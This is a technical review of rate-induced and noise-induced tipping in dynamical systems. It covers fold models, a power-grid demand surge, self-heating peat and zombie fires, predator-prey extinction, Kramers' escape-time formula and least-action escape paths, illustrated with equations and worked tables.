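| Speed of rise and return | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow | Tips | The base state is gone for too long |
| Moderate | Recovers | The forcing is back before the system has gone far |
| Fast | Tips | The system falls too far behind, and the return does not rescue it |
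| Very fast | Recovers | The pulse is over before the system has reacted |

Forcing that peaks just short of the fold can have two critical rates, and the system tips at rates between them. In the plotted case, the system does not tip at ρ = 0.5, whether or not the forcing returns. At ρ = 0.9 it tips if the forcing stays at its peak but recovers if the forcing returns, and at ρ = 1.7 it tips either way.

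The pulse is symmetric, so a faster return always comes with a faster rise. The diagram therefore doesn't show how fast to reverse a rise that has already happened, which is what a manager in the middle of a crisis would need to know. Ritchie and colleagues mention pulses with unequal rates only as a possible generalisation.

### When the retreat causes the shift

A fast reversal of the forcing can also cause a collapse by itself. Suppose the forcing has brought a system close to a fold, and someone reverses it to avoid crossing the threshold. If the branches tilt the other way, the base state rises as the forcing retreats, and the hilltop rises behind it. If the reversal is fast enough, the system lags behind the base state, the hilltop overtakes it, and it collapses. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek named this return tipping.

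In Ritchie and colleagues' example, A = 1.5, s = −4 and λ retreats from −0.1 to −0.5. The base state moves from 2.22 up to 4.21 and the hilltop moves from 1.58 to 2.79, so a system still at 2.22 is now below the hilltop. The system does not collapse with ρ = 1, but with ρ = 3 it falls to zero, even though the forcing has only moved away from the fold.

The same condition as before, with the signs reversed, limits a sudden retreat. The square root of the distance to the fold may grow by up to 1/4, which allows an instant retreat to λ = −0.32. Jumping to −0.3, letting the system settle, and then jumping to −0.5 would be safe, but a single jump to −0.5 would not. This plan requires knowing the direction of the tilt and the position of the hilltop, so a manager who knows only that a threshold is near cannot use it.

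### Herbivores that cannot keep up

Scheffer and others proposed the plant–herbivore model in 2008. Plants grow and compete with each other, herbivores eat them, and herbivores die at a given rate. In the model, more food is not always better for the herbivores. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek give the example of rabbits, which graze more as small plants grow faster but avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators and cannot reach the tops of tall plants.

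Ritchie and colleagues raise two rates together: plant growth from 0.5 to 0.6 a day, and herbivore mortality from 0.125 to 0.128 a day. This is about half the change needed to reach the fold. With the parameter values that reproduce their published fold, herbivores multiply only while plant biomass is between about 10.7 and 17.7 grams per square metre at the start of the ramp, and between about 11.5 and 16.5 at the end.

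In the new base state, plant biomass is nearly the same as before because there are about a third more herbivores to eat the extra growth. Their numbers can grow by at most 0.65% a day at the start of the ramp and 0.32% a day at the end, so an increase of a third takes six weeks to three months even with ideal food.

The simulations match this estimate. When the ramp takes about 100 days to rise from 10% to 100% of the full change, the herbivores keep up. At about 66 days, the system ends on the edge state. At 30 days, the plants outgrow the window before there are enough herbivores to hold them back. The herbivores then decline as the plants get taller, which lets the plants grow taller still, until only plants remain, at 30 grams per square metre.

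For a rise and return, this model has at most two critical rates, while the ocean-circulation model and the tilted fold have up to three. The similarity of the three diagrams is the best evidence that the tilted fold captures something general. But all three models are small, and Ritchie and colleagues present them as a guide to the kinds of behaviour to expect and make no quantitative predictions.

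### A surge in demand

Their third model is a small power grid, in which two generators supply a load. Its variables are two phase angles, a rotation speed and the voltage at the load, and the forcing is the demand for reactive power, which doubles from 5 to 10 in the model's units. This stays below the critical level at which the normal state would vanish. If demand rises slowly, the grid copes. At the three higher rates that Ritchie and colleagues show, the outcome depends on what happens afterwards:

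| Rate parameter | Demand rises and stays | Demand rises and falls back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Blackout | Blackout |
| 130 | Blackout | Voltage dips, then recovers slowly |
| 400 | Blackout | No noticeable disruption |

The grid has infinitely many stable states with the same voltage, whose phase angles differ by full turns. In the middle case, a pulse can push the grid from one of these states to the next. The voltage drops during the slip, which customers would notice, but the grid ends in practically the same state it started in.

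Ritchie and colleagues connect the model to England's 1990 World Cup semi-final (which they mistakenly place at the European Championship), when Britain came close to a blackout. The National Grid had prepared for a surge in demand at the final whistle, but the match went to extra time and penalties. When it ended, demand rose so quickly that the controllers had too little time to react. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the problem to the rate of the rise rather than its peak.

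They say only that the near miss was "arguably" the result of rate-induced effects, and this caution is justified. The slow element was the staff and the power stations they had to bring online, while the model describes voltages and phase angles without any controllers. The paper does not simulate that evening or report how much demand rose. A wrong forecast of when the surge would come also explains part of the trouble, and that explanation does not require a critical rate. The episode shows that operators can respond only at a limited speed, which makes rate-induced tipping plausible in grids, but it does not confirm this model.

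### Boundaries that are not sharp

The base states so far have been resting points, so a given ramp at a given rate has only one outcome. If the base state is a cycle, the outcome can depend on where in the cycle the system is when the forcing changes.

Suppose a system moves around a circle of radius 1, inside a basin boundary of radius 2 with the same centre, and the centre of both circles suddenly jumps sideways. A jump shorter than 1 leaves the system inside the new boundary wherever it is in its cycle, and a jump longer than 3 always leaves it outside. After a jump of 2, the system escapes from 58% of the cycle and returns from the rest.

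Alkhayuon and Ashwin described this in 2018 as partial tipping, and Ritchie and colleagues expect the related phase tipping to be one of the complications in more realistic models. The single critical rate is replaced by a range of rates at which the system tips from some phases but not from others. For an animal population with boom and bust years, the same drought might be harmless in one year and fatal in another.

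The theory above assumes that the threshold is a smooth surface with two clear sides. Wieczorek and colleagues leave "irregular" thresholds, which fold back on themselves infinitely often, for future work. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of the Atlantic circulation by Lohmann and Ditlevsen in which the threshold appears to be of this fractal kind.

When a boundary is fractal, measuring the starting state more precisely does little to improve prediction. Halving the measurement error would halve the share of starting states whose fate is uncertain if the boundary were smooth, but with a fractal boundary that share shrinks in proportion to the error raised to some power α below 1. If α is 0.1, measuring ten times more precisely reduces the uncertain share by only about a fifth. A critical rate may still exist in principle, but with safe and dangerous rates finely interleaved around it,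 it can't be used to determine whether a given rate is safe.

### What counts as having tipped

There is no agreed definition of a tipping point. Ashwin and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no rigorous definition was universally accepted beyond "a type of bifurcation point", and that this definition excluded tipping caused by noise or speed. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek quote the layman's definition, a large and sudden change caused by small and slow external changes. This hardly fits an abrupt shift caused by a fast external change.

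Definitions by end point depend only on whether the pullback attractor ends up at the new base state. A long lag on the way does not count as tipping, which meets the objection that Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau raised against definitions based on distance. End-point definitions require the forcing to settle, so they do not cover steady drift, but the definition that Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau prefer does.

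Definitions based on where the system ends up also differ. Ashwin and colleagues require the system to track its base state at all sufficiently slow rates and to end elsewhere at some faster rate. Wieczorek and colleagues require only that at some rate the system ends on a state that is not stable, while at another rate it does not. Under this broader rule, a ramp that crosses a fold can also cause rate-induced tipping, because slow passage can lead to one new state and fast passage to another, with a critical rate between them. The rule also covers large excursions after which the system ends in the expected state, if the system passes through an edge state at the critical rate.

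Some damaging excursions satisfy neither rule, because the system ends in the right state at every rate of change and only strays further along the way when the change is faster. Wieczorek and colleagues treat these as a separate, quantitative kind of tipping, whose critical rate depends on how large a departure one chooses to count. That choice is natural for engineers, whose equipment has tolerances, but mathematicians who want tipping to be a property of the equations have more reason to object to it.

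The word "point" is also confusing, because rate-induced tipping has no critical level of forcing and no obvious moment when it happens. The threshold that decides the outcome moves with the forcing, and Wieczorek and colleagues define it so that a state on it stays on it. An undisturbed run therefore cannot cross it, and a run that ends in collapse was on the wrong side from the beginning, given the rest of the ramp. At a definite time, the run does cross the threshold that would apply if the forcing were frozen at its current value. By then the full ramp had already determined the outcome, but if the forcing reversed soon afterwards instead, the system might still recover.

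## Tipping by speed when there is only one stable state

A system with only one stable state can make a very large excursion when the forcing changes too fast, and may take decades to return, but it cannot end up in a different state for good. The check for basin instability does not detect these excursions, because every starting point lies in the same basin. The known examples have at least two variables, one of which responds much faster than the other.

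### A fast variable, a slow one and a fold

Ashwin and colleagues give a small example, which in its simplest form is

0.01 dx₁/dt = x₂ + λ + x₁(x₁ − 1)

dx₂/dt = −x₁.

The factor 0.01 makes x₁ the fast variable. Near the base state, x₁ recovers in about 0.01 time units, while x₂ takes about 1. If λ is constant, the only resting state is x₁ = 0, x₂ = −λ, and it is stable for every value of λ.

Let h = x₂ + λ, which is how far the slow variable is from its resting value. Because h hardly changes while x₁ adjusts, x₁ moves to where its own equation balances, at h = x₁(1 − x₁). This curve is an arch that rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 0.25 at x₁ = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x₁ = 1. After a small nudge, x₁ returns to the rising half but moves away from the falling half. Mathematicians call the arch the slow surface (or critical manifold) because the system moves along it at the pace of the slow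 variable. The top of the arch is the fold. Once h exceeds 0.25, x₁ has no resting value and quickly runs away.

Now let λ rise at a steady speed r. The forcing adds r to h in every time unit and the slow variable takes away x₁, so

dh/dt = r − x₁.

The system settles when x₁ = r. On the safe half of the arch, x₁ is at most 0.5, so the slow variable cannot retreat faster than 0.5, which is the critical rate. At r = 0.4 the system settles at x₁ = 0.4 and h = 0.24, just under the fold, and trails its base state from there. At r = 0.6 the safe half has no such resting point. If x₁ responded instantly, the system would reach the fold after 0.64 time units, when λ has risen by only 0.39, and x₁ would then increase rapidly.

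In the general version, the slow variable falls at the speed x₁ + x₁² + … + x₁ᴺ, where N is an odd number. The critical rate is this sum at the fold,

r_c = 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᴺ,

which is 1/2 for N = 1 and 31/32 for N = 5. With N = 1 the example is somewhat crude, because the base state does not attract every starting point and the run at r = 0.6 simply diverges. From N = 5 upwards it attracts them all, so the system comes back once the drift stops. The fold is still a threshold, but there is no second basin on the other side of it.

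The critical rate depends on the slow variable. Applied to x₁ alone, with its recovery rate of 100 and its distance of 0.5 to the fold, the lag formula for a linear system would give a critical rate of 50, a hundred times too high. At the actual critical rate, the forcing moves by only 0.005 during one relaxation time of x₁. Ashwin and colleagues conclude that tracking is guaranteed only if the forcing is very slow even compared with the slow variable.

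The same paper also covers a drift that slows down, with λ growing logarithmically so that its speed starts at ρ and declines as λ rises. For a system that starts at rest with λ = 0, the critical value of ρ is about 0.99, almost twice the limit for steady drift. The system can withstand this faster start because the speed halves within about one time unit, before the slow variable has fallen too far behind.

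### Excitability

Physiologists knew of this kind of behaviour long before the term rate-induced tipping existed. A nerve cell barely reacts to a weak stimulus, but fires a full pulse in response to a slightly stronger one and then returns to rest. Systems that behave this way are called excitable. Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues (2010), in *Excitability in ramped systems*, extended the idea from short stimuli to steady ramps. They distinguish two types of threshold. In type A, the threshold belongs to an unstable state, and the size of the response jumps when the stimulus crosses it. In type B, there is no such unstable state, and the response grows very steeply but continuously. A system with a fold in its slow surface is of type B.

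The band of intermediate responses is extremely thin. In the peat model described below, two runs start with carbon stocks that differ only in the eighteenth decimal place, yet one returns directly and the other first makes the full excursion. The theory therefore gives a critical range of rates instead of a single critical rate, but in this case no measurement could distinguish the range from a single rate.

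For a general class of systems with a fold of this kind, Wieczorek and colleagues traced the critical ramping rate to a special point on the fold called a folded saddle. Almost everywhere else on the fold the system drops off, but at this point a path can cross to the repelling half of the slow surface and follow it for a while. Such a path, called a canard, separates the runs that track from those that tip. They originally claimed that a folded saddle was necessary and sufficient for a critical rate. In a correction, Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues (2011) kept only the claim that it is sufficient. Under steady drift, the example with x₁ and x₂ has a critical rate without a folded saddle, because its limit is how fast the slow variable can retreat.

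### Peat that heats itself

The example was a stand-in for a real concern. Peat soils hold an estimated 400 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which is comparable to the amount in the atmosphere. Microbes decompose the peat, and this releases heat. Warmer microbes work faster, so they release more heat. Luke and Cox described this feedback with two equations and gave the resulting runaway the name "compost-bomb instability". With the parameter values that Wieczorek and colleagues use, the equations are

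dC/dt = 1.055 − C k(T)

0.064 dT/dt = C k(T) − 0.129 (T − Tₐ).

C is the mass of carbon, in kilograms, under a square metre of ground, T is the soil temperature and Tₐ the air temperature in °C, and time is in years. Plant litter adds 1.055 kg of carbon a year. The decay rate k(T) is 1% a year at 0 °C and grows 2.5-fold for every 10 °C of warming. The last term is the heat that escapes to the air. Soil temperature is the fast variable, with a response time of about half a year. Carbon is the slow variable and takes about 47 years to turn over when the air is at 0 °C.

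At any fixed air temperature there is one stable state, in which the soil is 8.1 °C warmer than the air. The fold is where the soil is 10.9 °C warmer than the air, because beyond that point extra warmth speeds up heat production more than heat loss. With the air at 0 °C, the stable carbon stock is 50.0 kg, only slightly below the fold at 52.0 kg.

Warming the air lowers both numbers by about 9% per degree. If the air suddenly warms to 1 °C, the fold drops to 47.4 kg while the soil still holds 50 kg. The soil then heats up, the microbes consume the carbon, and the temperature falls again only when most of it is gone. If the air warms slowly, decay removes carbon fast enough to keep it below the fold.

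Wieczorek and colleagues derive a critical warming rate of about 0.08 °C per year, or 8 °C per century, for an initial air temperature of 0 °C. In their formula, the critical rate falls by a factor of 2.5 for every 10 °C below that. Peat that starts at −10 °C would tip at about 0.03 °C per year if it received the same amount of litter. Cold soils are more vulnerable in the model because they hold more carbon and lose it more slowly.

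Ritchie and Sieber also describe a feedback in which the released carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere, which then warms the soil. The two equations leave it out because the modeller sets the air temperature in advance, so the runaway in the model comes entirely from the heat inside the soil.

### Adding depth

The model treats the soil as one well-mixed box. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2021), in *The compost bomb instability in the continuum limit*, tested whether the runaway still happens when heat has to travel up and down through the ground. In their simulations it did, and with less warming than in the box model with matching parameters. They had expected that diffusion might even out hot spots and make the runaway harder to trigger. But decay rises exponentially with temperature, so the hot layers add more heat than the cool layers save, and a model that uses only the average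 temperature underestimates the total heat produced.

With their parameters, however, it takes a sudden and lasting warming of about 10 °C to set off the runaway, whereas about 0.4 °C is enough in the original model. Much of this difference comes from how much the microbes heat the soil before the warming, which depends on the litter supply and on how well the ground holds its heat. The original model starts close to its fold because its soil is already 8 °C warmer than the air.

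Clarke and colleagues also tested daily and yearly temperature cycles. Daily swings would need an amplitude of around 100 °C to cause tipping, because the soil averages them out. A yearly cycle would need an amplitude of about 30 °C, which they consider plausible in parts of Siberia. At Cherskii, the Siberian station whose records the next model uses, monthly means range from −33.1 °C in January to 12.9 °C in July, an amplitude of 23 °C. Any soil that an ordinary year could tip would have lost its carbon long ago, so the more realistic danger is a seasonal cycle that becomes larger than the one under which the peat built up.

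For these runs, Clarke and colleagues held the carbon stock fixed because it barely changes within a year. They point out that this removes the dependence on rate. The stable temperature then disappears once the air is warm enough, which is an ordinary bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues mention that Kuehn treats tipping in systems with two timescales as a bifurcation of the fast part. The same event can also be described as tipping by speed. The full system has no bifurcation at any fixed air temperature, but its fast part loses its stable state when the slow part lags too far behind.

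### Zombie fires

In the original model the heating stops only when the fuel runs out, and the soil temperature can rise far above 100 °C. *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek, 2022) makes one change, which is that the microbes die off above a set temperature, 70 °C in the main runs. Heat production then falls at high temperatures, and the slow surface gains a second attracting part, where the soil stays hot for years while it uses up its carbon. This hot state is metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but not for ever.

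In the first of two scenarios based on Cherskii, the mean air temperature rises by about 4 °C over 200 years, roughly what the Arctic would see under 2 °C of global warming. The soil jumps to the hot state after 1.1 °C of warming. The ramp's steepest slope is about 0.05 °C per year, above the threshold of 0.03 °C per year that the earlier formula gives for such a cold site, so the two models agree.

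The second scenario adds a single heatwave to the normal seasons, and the soil again jumps to the hot state. In both cases it stays there for more than a decade and then spends over a century cooler than before, while its carbon builds up again. In the heatwave run, most of the soil's carbon goes into the air.

The heatwave that O'Sullivan and colleagues call realistic is much more severe than their comparison with the 2020 Arctic record of 38 °C suggests. That record was a brief peak, whereas their heatwave adds 20 °C to the July mean and the added warming stays above 10 °C for about three months. The slow-warming scenario is therefore the stronger result.

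Shorter heatwaves are safer in this model. When the air starts from a constant 0 °C and peaks at 15 °C, the soil tips if the heatwave lasts about 3.2 months (measured at half its height) and recovers if it lasts 1.6 months. The boundary is at about 2.4 months. A heatwave must last long enough to heat the soil. A gradual warming trend acts through the carbon stock instead, and tips the soil if it is too fast for the carbon to adjust. Some very slow pulses, lasting decades, are also harmless, and for certain peak temperatures there are up to three critical ranges.

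The name comes from peat fires that vanish from the surface, smoulder underground through the winter and reappear in spring. The usual explanation is that a surface wildfire keeps burning below ground. O'Sullivan and colleagues hypothesise that fast warming is a main cause and can start the underground burning without a surface fire.

Field evidence supports parts of the idea. Compost heaps heat themselves, and spontaneous combustion is the main cause of fires at composting facilities. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies that found microbial heat matters when permafrost thaws. Wieczorek and colleagues point to the Russian peat fires of summer 2010 as strong evidence that peat becomes unstable in warm, dry spells. None of this shows that the rate of warming caused the fires, because drought dries out peat, and a dry bog burns whether it warmed quickly or slowly. Temperature records from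 deep in the peat, taken before any surface fire, would be a much better test.

O'Sullivan and colleagues find good agreement with a more detailed simulation of Siberian permafrost by Khvorostyanov and others, in which the permafrost thaws, jumps to a hot state for about half a century and then cools suddenly. To reproduce this, they lowered the die-off temperature to about 30 °C. The comparison is between two models and does not include data from a real bog. They list soil moisture, ignition, random weather and the sideways spread of heat among the processes their model leaves out. Clarke and colleagues also leave out moisture.

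### Temporary collapse and permanent loss

The peat always recovers in these models, partly because they assume that litter keeps falling at 1.055 kg a year, even while the soil is at 70 °C. At that rate, replacing the 120 kg of carbon that the soil held at the start takes more than a century. If the plants died, recovery would take longer, or the ground might end up as something other than peat. The loss of carbon may therefore be irreversible on any timescale that matters to people, even though it is reversible in the equations.

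In population models, recovery from a collapse has been too easy. Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel (2019) modelled predators and prey in a habitat that gradually deteriorates. If it deteriorates too fast, both populations crash. But the state with no animals is unstable in their model, so the prey grows back from unrealistically low numbers, and the predators follow. Extinction occurred only when they added noise.

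*A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* removes this resurgence by giving the prey an Allee effect, which makes extinction a second stable state. For prey u and predators v, the equations are

ε du/dt = u(1 − φu)(u − a) − uv

dv/dt = v(u − 1),

where ε is small, a is the Allee threshold, and φ grows as the habitat's capacity for prey declines. Prey is the fast variable and predators the slow one. The predators play the same part as carbon in the peat model: a poorer habitat supports fewer of them, and their numbers must fall in time.

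Predator numbers fall only when the prey density u is below 1, and the fold limits how low u can get. With a = 0.5 and φ = 0.717, the fold is at u = 0.948, so predators can decline by at most 5% per time unit at the start of the ramp. If φ rises by 0.01 per time unit, the number of predators that the habitat can support falls by 3.5% per time unit, and the predators can decline that fast. If φ rises by 0.03 per time unit, the number falls by almost 11%, and there are soon too many predators for the prey. The prey crashes below the Allee threshold, and the predators then starve.

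The critical rate is approximately (1 − a)(2 − a)δ/2, where δ is how far φ starts above the value at which coexistence becomes unstable. For δ = 0.05 this gives 0.019, and including the next term gives 0.021, which agrees well with the numerical value. The populations die out even though the ramp moves φ away from this bifurcation, the only nearby threshold that an analysis at fixed conditions would find.

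## How random disturbances push a system out of a stable state

The standard model of noise-induced tipping keeps the landscape fixed and adds random pushes:

dx = −V′(x) dt + σ dW.

Here V(x) is the height of the landscape at x, so −V′(x) is the downhill pull. The term dW is white noise, which gives the system a random push in every short time step dt. The size of each push follows a bell curve with variance dt, and σ scales it. The pushes are independent and mostly cancel. The system leaves a valley only when a run of pushes happens to point uphill and arrives faster than the slope can undo it.

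### How long the wait is

For weak noise, Kramers' formula gives the mean time that a system takes to get from one valley to the next:

T ≈ 2π/√(V″(min)·|V″(top)|) × exp(2ΔV/σ²).

ΔV is the height of the barrier from the valley floor to the hilltop. V″(min) is the curvature of the landscape at the valley floor, which equals the system's recovery rate there. V″(top) is the curvature at the hilltop, a negative number, and its size is the rate at which the system moves away from the top. Noise is "weak" when σ²/2 is much smaller than ΔV.

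The formula comes from chemistry, where the barrier separates the reactants from the products. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, credits van 't Hoff and Arrhenius with the exponential part, and Eyring and Kramers with the factor in front of it. He notes that mathematicians did not prove the full formula for several variables until 2004. With several variables, the wait also depends on the shape of the pass, and is shorter when the pass is broad from side to side.

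The landscape V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hilltop at 0, with ΔV = 1/4. The curvatures are 2 and −1, so the factor in front is 2π/√2, about 4.4. The rest depends on the noise:

| Noise strength σ | Mean wait (time units) | Chance of tipping within 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 1,150 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 13,200 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 million | 0.08% |
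| 0.1 | 2 × 10²² | practically none |

For a system with one variable, the mean wait can also be calculated exactly, using a double integral that Berglund derives. At σ = 0.3 the exact value is about 1,260, so the approximate formula is 8 or 9% too low. The error shrinks as the noise weakens.

An error of that size is trivial compared with the effect of uncertainty in the inputs. If the true noise strength σ is 0.2 and someone measures it as 0.22, the predicted wait falls from 1.2 million to about 136,000 time units, so a 10% error in σ changes the predicted wait by a factor of about nine. For a real lake or ice sheet, nobody knows the barrier height either, so Kramers' formula helps explain what the wait depends on but can't reliably predict when the system will tip.

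The same sensitivity makes changes in the noise dangerous. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the wait a thousand times shorter, even though the valley keeps its shape. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) raise the possibility that faster and larger fluctuations could cause the climate to jump while the landscape stays the same. Feudel gives the Indian monsoon as an example of changing variability, with rainfall becoming more extreme.

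### A chance per unit time

Noise-induced tipping has no critical noise level. At any σ above zero, the system in this landscape will eventually cross the barrier, and a larger σ makes it cross sooner on average. Whether a state counts as stable therefore depends on how long one watches it. At σ = 0.2, the system is very likely to remain in the valley for a thousand time units but almost certain to leave it within ten million.

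Berglund, who credits the result to Day, sketches a proof that the distribution of waiting times before escape approaches an exponential curve as the noise weakens. The proof divides time into blocks that are long compared with the relaxation time. In each block, the system has the same small probability p of escaping. If it doesn't escape, it returns to near the valley floor, and the failed attempt has no effect on the next block. The number of blocks until escape is therefore like the number of throws needed to roll a six, and its average is 1/p.

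Waiting times of this kind vary widely. About 37% of them are longer than the mean, 14% are more than twice as long, and 10% are shorter than roughly a tenth of it. They are also memoryless, meaning that the expected remaining wait is the same however long the system has already stayed in its valley. The 100,000 years that Sutera calculated between climate jumps is an average of this sort, so his model had trouble explaining transitions that look periodic.

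The mean escape time is finite only because the valley holds the system in place. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) points out that a particle moving randomly on a flat landscape takes, on average, an infinite time to reach a given point. Some runs wander off in the other direction for so long that the average never settles.

White noise is an idealisation, however, and it contains arbitrarily strong runs of pushes. The weather, which acts as the noise in Hasselmann's picture, is chaotic but has physical limits. If the push never exceeds the steepest slope of the valley wall, which is 0.385 in this example, the system can never escape, yet a formula for white noise would still give a finite wait. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) therefore works out a version of the formula for chaotic forcing that is much faster than the system itself, and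 applies it to the Atlantic overturning circulation.

### The most likely way out

Noise can carry a system over the hill along endlessly many paths, and when the noise is weak nearly all escapes look alike. Freidlin and Wentzell explained this by giving every path a cost. At each moment, compare the path's velocity with the velocity the landscape would give the system on its own. The difference is the push that the noise must supply. Square it, halve it and add it up over time:

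I = ½ ∫ (dx/dt − f(x))² dt.

This total, I, is the action of the path, and the probability that the system follows the path is roughly exp(−I/σ²). A path that only rolls downhill has zero action. When σ is small, even a slightly larger action makes a path far less likely, so the path to the hilltop with the smallest action is by far the most likely.

The path of least action is easy to find in one dimension. Suppose the system climbs a slope of steepness s at speed v. The noise has to provide v + s, and one unit of distance takes a time of 1/v, so the action per unit of distance is (v + s)²/(2v). This is large at low speeds because the noise has to resist the slope for a long time, and at high speeds because the pushes have to be very strong. It is lowest at v = s, where it is 2s. The system therefore climbs as fast as it would have rolled down, and the action I for the whole climb is 2ΔV,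 twice the height of the hill. Substituting this into exp(−I/σ²) gives the exponential part of Kramers' formula.

The most likely escape is thus a fall to the valley floor reversed in time. In the example, the system takes about 3 time units to go from x = 0.9 to x = 0.1, after an average wait of more than a thousand at σ = 0.3. Because a system tipped by noise spends nearly all of its time near the valley floor and then leaves quickly, a record of it shows long quiet periods with abrupt jumps between them.

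When a system has several variables and its motion is not simply descent on a landscape, the path by which noise drives it out of a stable state usually differs from the path it follows back. Finding the escape path that needs the least forcing from the noise is then an optimisation problem. The quasipotential, the substitute landscape that Feudel mentions, measures the minimum forcing needed to reach each point. If it has a single lowest point on the basin boundary, almost every escape passes close to that point as the noise weakens. The method gives the exponent of the waiting time but not the factor in front, and Berglund knew of no rigorous calculation of that factor with this method.

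### Many small pushes or one large one

Individual pushes in this theory are tiny, and whether the system tips depends on how they add up before it recovers. For example, suppose a system at x = 1 in the same landscape receives a moderate kick of −0.6. It lands at 0.4, still on its own side of the hilltop, and starts to roll back. A second kick of −0.6 tips the system only if it comes within about 0.54 time units, roughly one relaxation time. After that, the system has recovered beyond 0.6, and the kick no longer carries it over the hilltop.

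Now suppose that large kicks are much more common than a bell curve allows. In heavy-tailed noise, the frequency of kicks larger than some size z falls only as a power of z, for example as (σ/z)^α, with α between 0 and 2. The system no longer needs a lucky run. It can sit at the bottom until one kick carries it past the hilltop. If the hilltop is a distance d away, the mean wait for weak noise is about

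T ≈ (d/σ)^α.

Under heavy-tailed noise, the wait before the system leaves its valley no longer grows exponentially as the noise weakens, and it doesn't depend on the height of the barrier. For α = 1.5, halving the noise strength lengthens the wait by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. With white noise, halving σ from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthens it by a factor of 12,000. Doubling the height of the landscape everywhere, while leaving the valleys and the hilltop where they are, raises the white-noise wait at σ = 0.3 from 1,150 to about 149,000. The same change makes no difference to the heavy-tailed wait, because a single large kick carries the system past the hilltop, however high it is.

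An observer who assumed bell-curve noise when the real noise had heavy tails would greatly overestimate the safety of a deep, narrow valley. The waiting times alone would not reveal the mistake, because large kicks that arrive independently of one another also produce exponentially distributed waits. The record of an escape would look different, however, with a single sudden jump under heavy-tailed noise and a climb over several relaxation times under bell-curve noise.

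In Feudel's shock-induced tipping, the disturbance happens once and need not follow any statistical pattern. Researchers can calculate a mean waiting time only if they know how often such shocks occur. The relevant quantity is the smallest displacement that puts the system in another basin, which is 1 in the example above. Feudel connects this to Holling's measure of ecological resilience. For a system with a few variables, this displacement is the shortest distance to the basin boundary, but for a large network researchers have to search for it by optimisation. Halekotte and Feudel did this for networks of plants and their pollinators and found that the species at greatest risk were specialists and those with only a few links to the core of the network.

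Few real disturbances are clearly either noise or shocks. The coral reef that Feudel uses as an example of a shock suffered two devastating cyclones as well as the epidemic. Whether these three events count as a short run of noise or as three separate shocks depends on whether the reef could recover between them.

### Noise on a moving landscape

Noise and speed combine in a simple way when the drift is steady. In the travelling frame, the small equation from the earlier sections is dy/dt = y² − (μ − r), with r for the drift speed and μ for the critical rate. The landscape in this frame is fixed and has a barrier of

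ΔV = (4/3)(μ − r)^(3/2).

Drift lowers the barrier long before it removes it. Both curvatures have size 2√(μ − r), so Kramers' formula applies directly. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5:

| Drift speed r | Barrier | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 135,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 190 |

At half the critical rate (r = 0.5), the average wait before tipping is 700 times shorter than without drift. Without noise, the system would never tip at this rate, and without drift it would take 135,000 time units on average. An analysis of only the frozen system would give 135,000 at any drift speed, because the frozen barrier stays at 1.33.

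A real ramp also lasts only a limited time. If λ rises by 3 at a speed of 0.5, the ramp lasts 6 time units, and with a mean wait of 190 the chance of escape in that time is about 3%. Halving the speed to 0.25 doubles the duration to 12 time units but lowers the chance of escape to about 0.3%.

This calculation becomes rough for S-shaped ramps because the drift speed keeps changing. In *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping*, Ritchie and Sieber treat that case with a ramp of height 6, for which the critical value of the rate parameter ρ is 1/6. They simulated many runs at each combination of speed and noise and counted how many escaped. At the critical rate with noise strength σ = 0.63, about 70% did. By Kramers' formula, noise of that strength alone would tip fewer than 1% of runs over the simulation's 20 time units. The share of escapes rises smoothly with both speed and noise.

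They also estimated these probabilities without thousands of runs, by following the cloud of possible states around the undisturbed path and calculating how much of it leaks out of a strip extending 1.5 units to each side. The simplest version assumes that the cloud always has the shape it would settle into if the drift stayed at its current speed. This works well up to about ρ = 0.1 but overestimates the risk for faster ramps with weak noise. A more detailed version works well almost everywhere up to 0.14, the limit of the range they considered. Beyond that, the undisturbed path itself passes through a stretch where neighbouring states move away from it, and the cloud changes too quickly for either version, so probabilities closest to the critical rate, where a formula would be most useful, still have to come from simulation.

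Below the critical rate, the most likely escape happens during the ramp. Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, studied the same equation with a ramp of height 3 and a critical ρ of 4/3. They considered three routes from the old valley to the new hilltop: climbing the hill before the ramp starts, climbing it after the ramp ends, and crossing during the ramp. The first two have an action of 5.333. Slyman and Jones leave out the factor ½, so this is four times the barrier of 4/3. They proved that a path of the third kind exists at every rate up to the critical one. It passes the midpoint between valley and hilltop exactly when the ramp is half complete. Its action falls from 0.684 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.023 at ρ = 1.1.

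In simulations with ρ = 1 and σ = 0.15, 193 of 3,000 runs tipped, which is 6.4%. The runs that tipped followed the predicted path closely. Their action values allow a rough check of that percentage. If recovery were linear, the square root of the action divided by σ would be the number of standard deviations by which the noise must push the system off its undisturbed path:

| ρ | Action | Standard deviations needed at σ = 0.15 | Estimated chance of tipping |
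|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.684 | 5.5 | 2 in 100 million |
| 0.75 | 0.226 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.054 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 1.1 | 0.023 | 1.0 | 16% |

The estimate for ρ = 1 is close to the simulated share. It also shows that the effect of noise weakens quickly at lower rates. At three quarters of the critical rate, noise of this strength tips one run in sixteen, and at three eighths it tips practically none. The abstract's phrase "well below the critical rate" is accurate for strong enough noise, but how far below depends on σ.

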